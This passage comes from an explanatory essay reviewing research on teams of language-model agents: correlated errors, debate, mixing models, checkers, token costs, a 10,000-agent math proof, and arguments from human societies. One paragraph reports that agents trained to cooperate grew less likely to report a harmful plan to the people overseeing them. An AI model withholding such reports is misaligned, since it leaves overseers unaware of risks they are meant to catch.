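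Some of this correlation exists because certain questions are hard for every copy. After the researchers adjusted for question difficulty, the correlation on the first multiple-choice test was 0.74 under debate, 0.33 under self-correction and 0.04 under noise. These figures are better evidence than the unadjusted ones that debate itself makes agents err on the same questions.

### How conversation makes agents more alike

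On arithmetic, agreement between pairs of agents rose from 0.51 before communication to 0.78 after debate, where 1 means all agents agree. On the first multiple-choice test, agreement started at 0.97, so debate could hardly raise it.

Bertalanič and Fortuna explain the increase with a simple model. An agent that disagrees with the team's most common answer has a small probability, a, of switching for each teammate it sees giving that answer. If it sees k teammates in each of t rounds, disagreement shrinks to about (1 − a)^(kt) of its original level. With a = 0.05, four teammates and three rounds, disagreement of 20 per cent falls to about 11 per cent. Two teammates and six rounds have the same effect, because only the product of k and t matters. In tests with several rounds, arrangements with the same product usually ended with similar levels of agreement. Restricting whom agents can see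 therefore does little to preserve variety if they also talk for more rounds. Adding agents doesn't help either, because the expression does not include the number of agents, N, and so the model predicts a fixed ceiling.

Most of the switches were improvements. In teams of ten working on arithmetic, agents went from wrong to right about 18 times as often as from right to wrong. But when an agent joins a majority that is already right, its own answer improves and the result of the vote stays the same. When the majority is wrong, switching removes the dissent that might have warned a user. After debate, all 30 agents gave the same wrong answer to 48 per cent of the graduate-level science questions, compared with 35 per cent after self-correction and 11 per cent in the noise condition.

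*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) also found that some small models confidently agree on false claims, and that the pattern of connections does little to predict what a group will conclude. If this holds more widely, the sparse networks that kept Zollman's simulated scientists from agreeing too early would do little to protect copies of a language model.

### Debate and a second look

Researchers have often credited debate with making teams more accurate. The control conditions suggest that most of the gain comes from giving agents a second chance to answer. The table gives the accuracy of 30-agent teams in per cent:

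| Test | Before revision | After self-correction | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 55.5 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 29.8 | 31.3 | 31.8 |
| Hard arithmetic problems | 10.0 | 28.2 | 26.4 |

On arithmetic, debate raised accuracy by 16 percentage points and self-correction by 18. All the differences between debate and self-correction were small enough to be due to chance. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as much input text for each effective agent, because every agent read its teammates' messages.

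The arithmetic gain is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the instructions required agents to state their answer before their reasoning, which gave them little chance to work through a problem in the first round. This doesn't undermine the comparison between debate and self-correction, since both used the same instructions.

A more serious limit is that the agents had little information to exchange, because they had the same role, the same information and no tools, and the questions were short. A team whose members had each read a different part of a large program would have more to exchange. The study ran its strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only on its own because the law predicted that a team of copies would be worth barely more than one, so that prediction remains untested.

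### Agents that take turns

Redundant agents mostly waste computing time, but agents that build on one another's messages can also make the answer worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to eight agents that spoke in turn, each reading the whole conversation so far. After three rounds, the first agent wrote the team's answer. Each team's agents ran on the same model but had different personalities and areas of expertise.

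With models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy only declined as teams grew. With models of about 70 billion, it often rose to a peak at a moderate team size and then fell. Larger teams also produce longer conversations, which can be harder for models to process, so the researchers padded every conversation to the same length with filler. Accuracy still rose and then fell. On abstract algebra, for example, the larger Qwen model scored 61 per cent with two agents, 73 per cent with four and 65 per cent with eight.

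Li and colleagues attribute the decline to difficulty coordinating. Reasoning becomes fragmented as it passes between agents, and early mistakes persist to the end. In one philosophy discussion, mid-sized teams filled the conversation with apologies and praise. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for an exact best team size is thin. The researchers used only 17 questions per subject and ran each three times, so the difference between four and eight agents on algebra is only four answers out of 51. The evidence for a decline on logical reasoning is stronger, since the larger Llama model lost 27 percentage points between one agent and eight.

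### Does mixing models restore independence?

If identical weights cause the problem, combining different models is the obvious remedy. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of identical agents with teams that had different models, different personas (such as "a careful logician") or both. Two agents that differed in both model and persona scored 67.7 per cent by voting, while 16 identical agents scored 65.3 per cent.

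The figure for identical agents is an average over three models of different ability, so the result doesn't show that two different agents would beat 16 copies of the best model.

Yang and colleagues also proposed a measure of variety, K*, that can be calculated without the right answers. A separate program converts each agent's reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. K* is roughly the number of different directions in which these lists point. For two agents whose texts have similarity s, the calculation produces two shares, (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. K* is 2 raised to the power of the shares' entropy, a measure in bits of how evenly they are spread. It is 2 if the texts have nothing in common (s = 0), 1.75 if s is 0.5, 1.22 if s is 0.9 and 1 if the texts are identical (s = 1).

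On a test of school science, K* and accuracy under voting were:

| Team | K* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same instructions | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Same model, different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models, same instructions | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Giving agents different personas raised K* three times as much as using different models did, but personas alone barely improved accuracy. An agent told to be a careful logician may phrase its reasoning differently but make the same mistakes, so a high K* does not guarantee that a team has more useful information.

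Different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people might cluster on them too, but the similarity of the better models' errors reduces the benefit of combining them.

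Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that above 1.3. The comparison with people is rough because the human range comes from other research, and a surprising event can make any group of forecasters wrong in the same direction.

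In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. Each model answered each request 50 times, and the researchers compared the embeddings of the responses. Responses to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. For the same request, one model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one.

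These scores make the models look more alike than they are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that two responses to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same request. But pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and four fifths of them used a river.

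People also like to compare time to a river, and nobody has yet collected a reliable set of human responses to the same requests, so the evidence can't show whether a group of models is less varied than a group of people. It does show that 15 models can produce far fewer than 15 ideas. Instructions can make the responses a little more varied. When the researchers asked for startling imagery or an unusual approach, the most common idea's share fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the responses that a labelling model could classify.

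Mixing models raises the ceiling for question-answering teams but does not remove it. When Bertalanič and Fortuna combined three model families in debating teams of 30, N_eff rose from 1.1 to 1.3 on the first multiple-choice test and from 1.8 to 2.3 on arithmetic. Mixing can also reduce accuracy if it adds weaker models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone.

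*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a better result from using agreement among different models to choose between 12 answers from one strong model. On one benchmark, this method chose the right answer 56.7 per cent of the time, compared with 36.7 per cent for the strong model's most common answer. The paper attributes the gain to the models' errors being less correlated. Combining models can therefore work well, but a designer has to measure how often they fail on the same questions instead of assuming that models with different names make different mistakes.

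### Repeated attempts with a checker

For 98.4 per cent of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. A vote discards a right answer that only one member gives, but a checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program or software that verifies each step of a formal proof, can pick it out.

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k separate attempts succeeds is

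1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, this is 63 per cent for 100 attempts and over 99 per cent for 500. In the physics example, the misconception makes 95 per cent of attempts fail on two fifths of the problems. Those failures decide the vote, but a perfect checker can ignore them:

| Copies | Accuracy by vote | Accuracy with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 11 | 60% | 77% |
| 101 | 60% | 99.8% |

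Both columns use the same copies. Their shared tendency to fail matters much less with a checker than with a vote, because only one copy has to be right instead of most of them.

Real problems differ more in difficulty, and a model may have almost no chance of solving some of them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) derives that if success probabilities follow a common statistical distribution, the share of problems still unsolved after a large number of attempts, k, falls roughly in proportion to k^(−a). The exponent a is smaller when more of the problems are nearly impossible. If a is 0.5, reducing the unsolved share to a tenth takes 100 times as many attempts. *VerilogMonkey* (2025) found this kind of slowdown in automatically checked code for designing computer chips. Success rates rose quickly at first, then more and more slowly over hundreds of attempts.

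Making a model better at single attempts doesn't always make its copies more useful. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines cases in which further training raises the success rate of one attempt but reduces the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. A model that keeps using the same method has fewer chances to find another one.

The benefit also depends on how good the checker is. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 60.3 to 68.9 per cent. But selection using a trained checker chose the right answer about 38 per cent of the time with either number of attempts.

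Even rare mistakes by a checker matter when right answers are rare too. Suppose one attempt in 100 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also one in every 100 wrong answers. About half of the accepted answers are then wrong, and making more attempts doesn't change that proportion.

Language models used as checkers can make the same mistakes as the models they check. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging weaker models overrates them because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) adds that consulting more judges with shared blind spots can make a team more likely to accept a wrong answer. Running a program or verifying a proof step by step avoids this problem, although tests can miss an error that nobody thought to test for.

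## Teams of AI agents, from a handful to ten thousand

When many copies of a model answer the same question, most of them add little. On a long job, such as building a website or researching a company, each agent can do a different part, so extra agents may help even if they are all alike. But an agent then has to divide the job, tell the others what to do and fit their work together. This coordination uses tokens, the words and parts of words that language models read and write, and that customers usually pay for. A fair test therefore compares a team with a single agent that can use as many tokens.

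### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and way of organising the agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks all required many steps with tools, and most teams had three or four agents. There were five arrangements:

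- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work without contact, and their results go into one answer without any comparison or vote.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out parts of the task, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents discuss the task and try to agree.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the other agents can also message one another.

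The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved under three of these arrangements:

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line computer work | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

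Financial analysis gained most because it divides easily. One agent can read the news about a merger, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on its operations. A single agent tended to go through these sources one after another without examining any of them closely.

Crafting lost the most because each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks of diorite in a grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check materials that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting, and the agents spent more effort on messaging each other than on the task.

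Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on web research (35 per cent) and office tasks (66 per cent). Across all tasks and types of team, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3 per cent, but results ranged from 81 per cent better to 70 per cent worse.

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times in centralised teams. These factors are estimates, based on the agents' transcripts, of the extra work that coordination failures create. When they counted failed tasks instead, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3. A lead agent did reduce some kinds of mistake. For example, the rate at which agents overlooked something they had already established was 8 per cent in centralised teams and 24 per cent among independent agents.

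### Did the teams have the same resources?

Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, by allowing each team member fewer steps. But they also report that centralised teams had almost the same success rate as single agents and about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps the budget was an upper limit, and single agents often finished well below it.

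If so, extra tokens may explain part of the gain in financial analysis. The losses in crafting are harder to dismiss because the teams failed despite using more tokens, but the limit on each agent's steps may have contributed.

The researchers also counted turns, in each of which an agent reasons and responds. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task and a hybrid team 44.3. For n agents, they fitted the formula

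turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The exponent is above 1, so the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. For ten agents the formula gives about 157 turns, so a budget of 4,800 tokens would allow about 30 tokens per turn, compared with 667 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues concluded that on a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little room to reason.

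The formula comes from averages for a few arrangements of agents, and the arrangement matters a lot. Three independent agents averaged 11.4 turns, compared with 26.1 for three decentralised ones. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, so the limit is not always three or four.

### Why gains shrink as the single agent improves

An agent that already solves 90 per cent of tasks leaves a team at most 10 percentage points to gain, but the team still has to pay for coordination. Kim and colleagues estimated that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45 per cent of tasks. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

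0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 per cent.

The general pattern is plausible, but the threshold is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first number, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number is exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The 260 results also came from only six sets of tasks, and after allowing for this, the researchers no longer treated the second number as a confirmed effect. They could still confirm that success rates are higher on tasks where a single agent does well, but that mostly shows that some tasks are easier than others.

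On the two programming benchmarks, the 45 per cent rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But each combination had only 20 tasks, so each score had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

Newer models can gain from a team well above that threshold. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams at building 50 complete web applications. A lead agent could give parts of the work to as many as five others at a time. The score is the percentage of tests that the finished application passed, and "effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons:

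| Model and effort | Score, alone | Score, team | Cost, alone | Cost, team | Minutes, alone | Minutes, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6 | 84.9 | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0 | 90.4 | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5 | 91.2 | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8 | 93.2 | $23.77 | $122 | 75 | 174 |

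Only the gain for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. That set-up also had the lowest single-agent score, which fits the idea that weaker agents have more to gain, though its single agent already scored 77.6 per cent. Vals AI let teams spend more than single agents, so its result doesn't contradict a rule about equal budgets, but it does show that a fairly strong agent can still benefit from help when the team spends more.

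On this benchmark, using a better model was a cheaper way to get a high score than adding agents. Claude Opus 5.5 working alone at medium effort scored about as well as the best GPT-6 Sol team, for less than half the price and in less time. GPT-6 Sol working alone at maximum effort scored about four points more than a team of GPT-6 Sol agents at medium effort, but it cost 1.6 times as much and took three times as long.

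Most of the extra cost came from reading, because each agent in a team needs the specification and its own work in its context, and the system resends both to the model at every step. With Opus at maximum effort, the lead's helpers read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for an agent working alone.

The two models also organised their teams differently. GPT-6 Sol's lead agent divided up the application within the first few minutes, and the other agents built the parts at the same time. The Opus lead usually wrote down how the parts would fit together, then started builders and testers in successive waves. Because each wave had to wait for the one before, the Opus teams took longer than a single agent. Vals AI ran each set-up only once, so another run might give somewhat different scores.

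According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, giving clear instructions and getting back a definite result. They have more trouble working as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A lead agent can treat the others as tools when it hands out separate parts of an application, but agents that have to debate every decision need to work as equals.

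### Training agents to work together

Agents may work poorly together partly because developers have mostly trained language models to complete tasks alone. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools to send messages, and encourages them to reach goals together. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said this behaviour is very difficult to train.

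Zarov and colleagues at the company General Reasoning describe a system, Avalon-M1-Mini, in which a "chief executive" agent can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents run on the same weights and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done so far. They share files and a message board, and each can read the complete record of a teammate's work. An agent sees new messages only between steps, so they don't interrupt its work.

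Zarov and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. With a team, it is hard to know whose behaviour to reinforce. If nine agents complete a project, one of them may have done nothing useful. The researchers gave every agent the same credit for the team's result. This sometimes rewards an idle agent, but over many attempts, teams with idle agents should do worse than teams without them.

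A shared reward alone does not give agents a reason to divide the work, because one agent might get the same result by working longer. The researchers therefore set a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, and rewarded teams for what they had achieved when time ran out. They also penalised teams that hired fewer agents than allowed, so the trained system's use of large teams is not evidence that large teams were worthwhile.

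After training, a team with eight specialists scored higher than a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 percentage points across all 16. The results varied widely:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Team of up to nine |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced olympiad proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Finding information on the web | 19.3% | 28.0% |
| In-depth research reports | 50.5% | 57.4% |
| Financial analysis | 38.1% | 42.5% |
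| Graduate-level science questions | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Fixing faults in software | 27.5% | 23.5% |
| Command-line computer work | 48.3% | 41.6% |

The gain on proofs is the largest in the table, at more than four times the average. As in Kim and colleagues' tests, there were gains on research and finance but not on fixing software or command-line work.

Training seems to matter, because the same arrangement lowered two other models' scores, each on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. One of them was Nemotron 3 Super, which the chip company NVIDIA developed from the same base model as Avalon-M1-Mini. Neither had practised with this message board, so the comparison doesn't show that they would do badly in every kind of team. About 90 per cent of Avalon-M1-Mini's training tokens came from teams, so more practice working alone might have raised its single-agent scores and narrowed the gap with its team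 scores.

The agents also changed how they organised themselves. At first, 71 per cent of opening plans gave each agent a different component to build, but by the end only 36 per cent did. The share of plans that separated building, testing and reviewing rose from 22 to 49 per cent, and the share of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. As they learned to cooperate, the agents checked more work as well as dividing more of it, although agents with the same weights may miss the same mistakes.

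Training affected behaviour outside the team too. In tests where an agent could join a harmful plan, nearly all agents refused throughout training. But in two of three scenarios, they became less likely to report the plan to the people overseeing them. Zarov and colleagues suspect this is because the training never rewarded such reports, but they did not test this.

### What remains at equal cost

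A team of nine agents normally writes far more than one agent, so its higher scores might come from the extra tokens instead of teamwork. To test this, Zarov and colleagues let a single agent keep thinking until it had written as many tokens as a team. Across 12 benchmarks, this agent achieved about four fifths of the team's average gain over an ordinary single agent.

When eight agents worked independently and a selector chose one of their answers, the average score was also about the same as a team's. Little of the average gain therefore depended on communication between agents, though communication may matter much more on particular tasks.

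Even this comparison may favour teams, because the researchers equalised only the tokens that agents wrote. Agents also have to read, and reading accounted for most of the extra cost in Vals AI's teams. A single agent with the same total budget for reading and writing might recover more than four fifths of the gain.

Teams had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching similar scores about three times as fast as a single agent with equal output tokens and nearly twice as fast as the independent agents. The researchers calculated these times by recording which steps had to wait for others and working out how long all the steps would take on a standard system, so that a busy computer would not distort the result.

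If nine agents finish a job in a third of the time one agent takes, the work done per hour triples, so the scaling exponent b for speed is log 3 / log 9, or 0.5. Each agent contributes a third as much per hour as it would working alone, so using nine may make sense only when speed matters more than saving money.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows what might limit larger teams. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and N agents can divide the rest perfectly, the job finishes

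1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

times sooner. The table gives the result for three values of s:

| Share done in sequence | 9 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 times sooner | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 5 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 8.3 | 50 | 99 |

The threefold speed-up is what a team of nine would achieve if a quarter of its work had to happen in sequence. If that share stayed the same, ten thousand agents would finish only about four times as fast as one. The calculation leaves out the time agents spend communicating, which could make large teams slower still. But a bigger project may have a smaller sequential share.

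Longer tasks also give a team time to make up for a slow start. On EdgeBench, a set of long research and engineering tasks, teams were behind a single agent at first because they were hiring and planning. Those with two or four specialists overtook it after about 24 minutes and stayed ahead for the rest of the 12 hours. Zarov and colleagues found that the relationship between a team's size and its output also depended on how open-ended the task was. This makes sense because a research project can nearly always use another experiment, while a program with a fixed specification needs a limited amount of code.

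### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a team about a thousand times larger than any of these to solve a famous math problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

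OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company put agents running an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, and on several easier ones. The agents worked in groups and could message only others in their group. Groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth while others tried to prove the opposite.

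The agents first succeeded on a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the remaining problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They later switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model when it became available.

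Staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and added them to new instructions. The group that found the proof had received such instructions. It had about 10,000 agents working at the same time and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in a form a computer could check.

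This procedure resembles that of the partly divided groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment, which explored separately before sharing what they had found. But here people decided when the groups would share, and used another system to choose what to pass on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, so the group that solved the problem was not left to organise itself.

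The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs. If each message had a single recipient, at least 94 per cent of those pairs never exchanged one. Messages readable by many agents could have connected more pairs.

OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million at that price, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run.

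### Why the run doesn't measure returns to size

The proof shows that a very large collective of agents, with some human direction, can solve a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. It's unclear how much the collective's size mattered, because OpenAI hasn't reported an attempt by a smaller team or a single agent with the same model and information.

A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to produce 130 billion tokens, so producing them in a few days required running many agents at once. But one agent, or a hundred, might have found the proof with far fewer tokens, since much of the 130 billion may have gone to duplicated work or failed approaches.

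Comparing the Euler and Navier–Stokes runs doesn't solve this problem. The second run used about 100 times as many agents, but it also had a different goal, a better model and the solution to the first problem, so a researcher could not tell which change made the difference. OpenAI also acknowledges that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had already solved another version of the Euler problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Their work suggests that a small group could make progress on closely related questions, but it isn't a controlled comparison either.

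The returns would also depend on what the 10,000 agents were doing. If each searched alone, with the same small chance of finding the proof in any hour, they would find it on average 10,000 times sooner than one agent would, in the same expected number of agent-hours. If the proof instead required a long chain of ideas, each depending on the last, most of the extra agents could only have sped up individual steps. The returns would differ again if the agents combined separate discoveries. OpenAI's totals for messages and tokens are consistent with all three possibilities.

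The studies differ most in how well they separate the effect of a team from the effect of the resources it used:

| Source | Agents | Task | Control for computing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | mostly up to 4, some tests up to 9 | six kinds of multi-step task | same token budget, but teams seem to have used more | from 81% better to 70% worse than one agent |
| Vals AI | a lead and up to 5 helpers at once | building 50 web applications | none; teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much | one significant gain in four comparisons |
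| Zarov and colleagues | up to 9 | 16 benchmarks, 12 of them at equal tokens | equal output tokens | one agent recovers four fifths of the gain; teams about 3 times sooner |
| OpenAI | about 100, then about 10,000 | Euler and Navier–Stokes problems | no smaller team for comparison | solved both |

Understanding AI says large teams of agents can turn computing power into better performance, at least up to a point. To find that point, researchers would have to give the same problem to teams of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies of one model, several times at each size, with the same total number of tokens and the same human help. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, three attempts at each size would cost nearly $100 million if each attempt used as many tokens as the Navier–Stokes run. Researchers would also need a new problem, because future models may learn the published proof during training.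 Testing teams on a series of easier unsolved problems would cost less and would show whether the best team size grows with the difficulty of the problem.

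## Arguing from human societies to AI

People who expect societies of agents to become far more intelligent than their members usually argue from history rather than from tests of agent teams. Humans became powerful by organising themselves into larger and better connected groups, so machines should too. Evans and colleagues make an ambitious version of this argument in a short essay, which amounts to five steps:

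1. Each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation, not from better individual brains.
2. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, do better because they simulate a debate between several points of view. Nobody trained them to do this.
3. Strong reasoning is therefore social, even inside a single mind.
4. AI agents can copy themselves, divide a task among the copies and combine the results, so they can form very large societies.
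5. The next leap in intelligence will therefore come from societies of people and agents, not from one giant mind.

They picture eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions.

### Did earlier leaps come from social organisation?

Their history begins with primates, whose intelligence, they say, grew with the size of their social groups rather than the difficulty of their habitats. Language then let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy allowed institutions to do things that no member fully understood. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding its role in the economy.

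The claim about primates comes from the social brain hypothesis of the Oxford psychologist Robin Dunbar. In 1992 he compared 38 genera of primates and found that those living in larger groups had a larger neocortex, a region involved in memory and learning, relative to the rest of the brain. He found no such link with the share of fruit in their diet. But *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien et al., 2017) compared 144 species, accounting for body size and shared ancestry, and found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Neither group size nor mating system helped to predict brain size. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien suggests that fruit is harder to find and extract than leaves, and supplies more of the energy that a large brain needs.

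Dunbar, in *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On* (2023), replied that diet limits how large a brain can grow, while the need to live in larger groups is what made a larger brain worth having. He reported that path analysis, a method for testing chains of causes, supports this view. But path analysis can't establish the direction of a simple chain by itself. Group size, brain size and diet would be correlated in the same pattern whether the chain ran from group size through brain size to diet or from diet through brain size to group size.

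Dunbar also objected that group size cannot determine brain size, because an animal's brain finishes growing long before the animal reaches its adult group. That is true within one lifetime, but DeCasien and colleagues compared species that evolved over millions of years, and Dunbar's own hypothesis is that larger groups led to larger brains over that timescale.

Later studies give some support to both social and ecological explanations of primate brain size. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, found that brains became relatively larger when species moved to more complex social systems and smaller when they moved to eating leaves. Group size itself had a slightly negative effect, which came entirely from lemurs and their close relatives. *Why big brains?* (2021) reports some links between brain size and social life,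 but more consistent ones with diet and other ecological factors. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, compared 31 pairs of species and concluded that brains grew as primates formed larger groups for protection against predators, but that large increases were possible only in species that ate more fruit.

Even if Dunbar is right, his hypothesis doesn't support the first step of the argument. He claims that individual brains improved because life in larger groups favoured individuals with larger brains. In *Graph Minds*, Rao distinguishes the idea that brains evolved to handle social politics from the idea that they evolved so that groups could think together.

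Language and writing are much better examples, because they let people build on knowledge that nobody could have worked out alone. But they amplified an ability that other primates lack, so a million chimpanzees in constant contact would not develop bureaucracy. The history suggests that social organisation can multiply the abilities of capable individuals, which is a weaker claim than saying that individual ability never caused a leap.

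Recent AI is also an awkward case. Evans and colleagues count language models as a continuation of social intelligence because they learn from the accumulated writing of millions of people. But weak and strong models have learned from much of the same writing, so much of the difference between them comes from their size and training.

### Debate inside one model

The evidence that reasoning models simulate debates comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), by Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including two built from the same base models as the reasoning ones. They then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for signs of conversation in the written reasoning. After accounting for length, they found that DeepSeek-R1's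 reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain a question followed by its answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift in perspective.

The study counts "wait, that can't be right" as a conflict between perspectives, but a person working alone may also write this. The researchers checked whether Gemini could tell speakers apart in transcripts of real debates, and it attributed 82 per cent of the words correctly when there were two speakers. This test doesn't show that a text with one author contains several speakers. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion.

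They also tested whether conversation causes better reasoning. They took a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and separated its internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to become active in a particular kind of text. One feature responds to words such as "Oh!" that express surprise or realisation, and about two thirds of the passages that activated it were conversational. The researchers then gave the model 1,024 arithmetic puzzles that involved combining given numbers to reach a target. From a baseline of 27.1 per cent, accuracy rose to 54.8 per cent when they strengthened the feature and fell to 23.8 per cent when they suppressed it.

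This is good evidence that the feature affects performance, but weaker evidence that conversation does. Strengthening random conversational features improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening random non-conversational ones, so most of the 28-point gain seems specific to the surprise feature. The model also checked its results against the target almost six more times per puzzle, and a feature that prompts more checking could improve accuracy without creating anything like a society.

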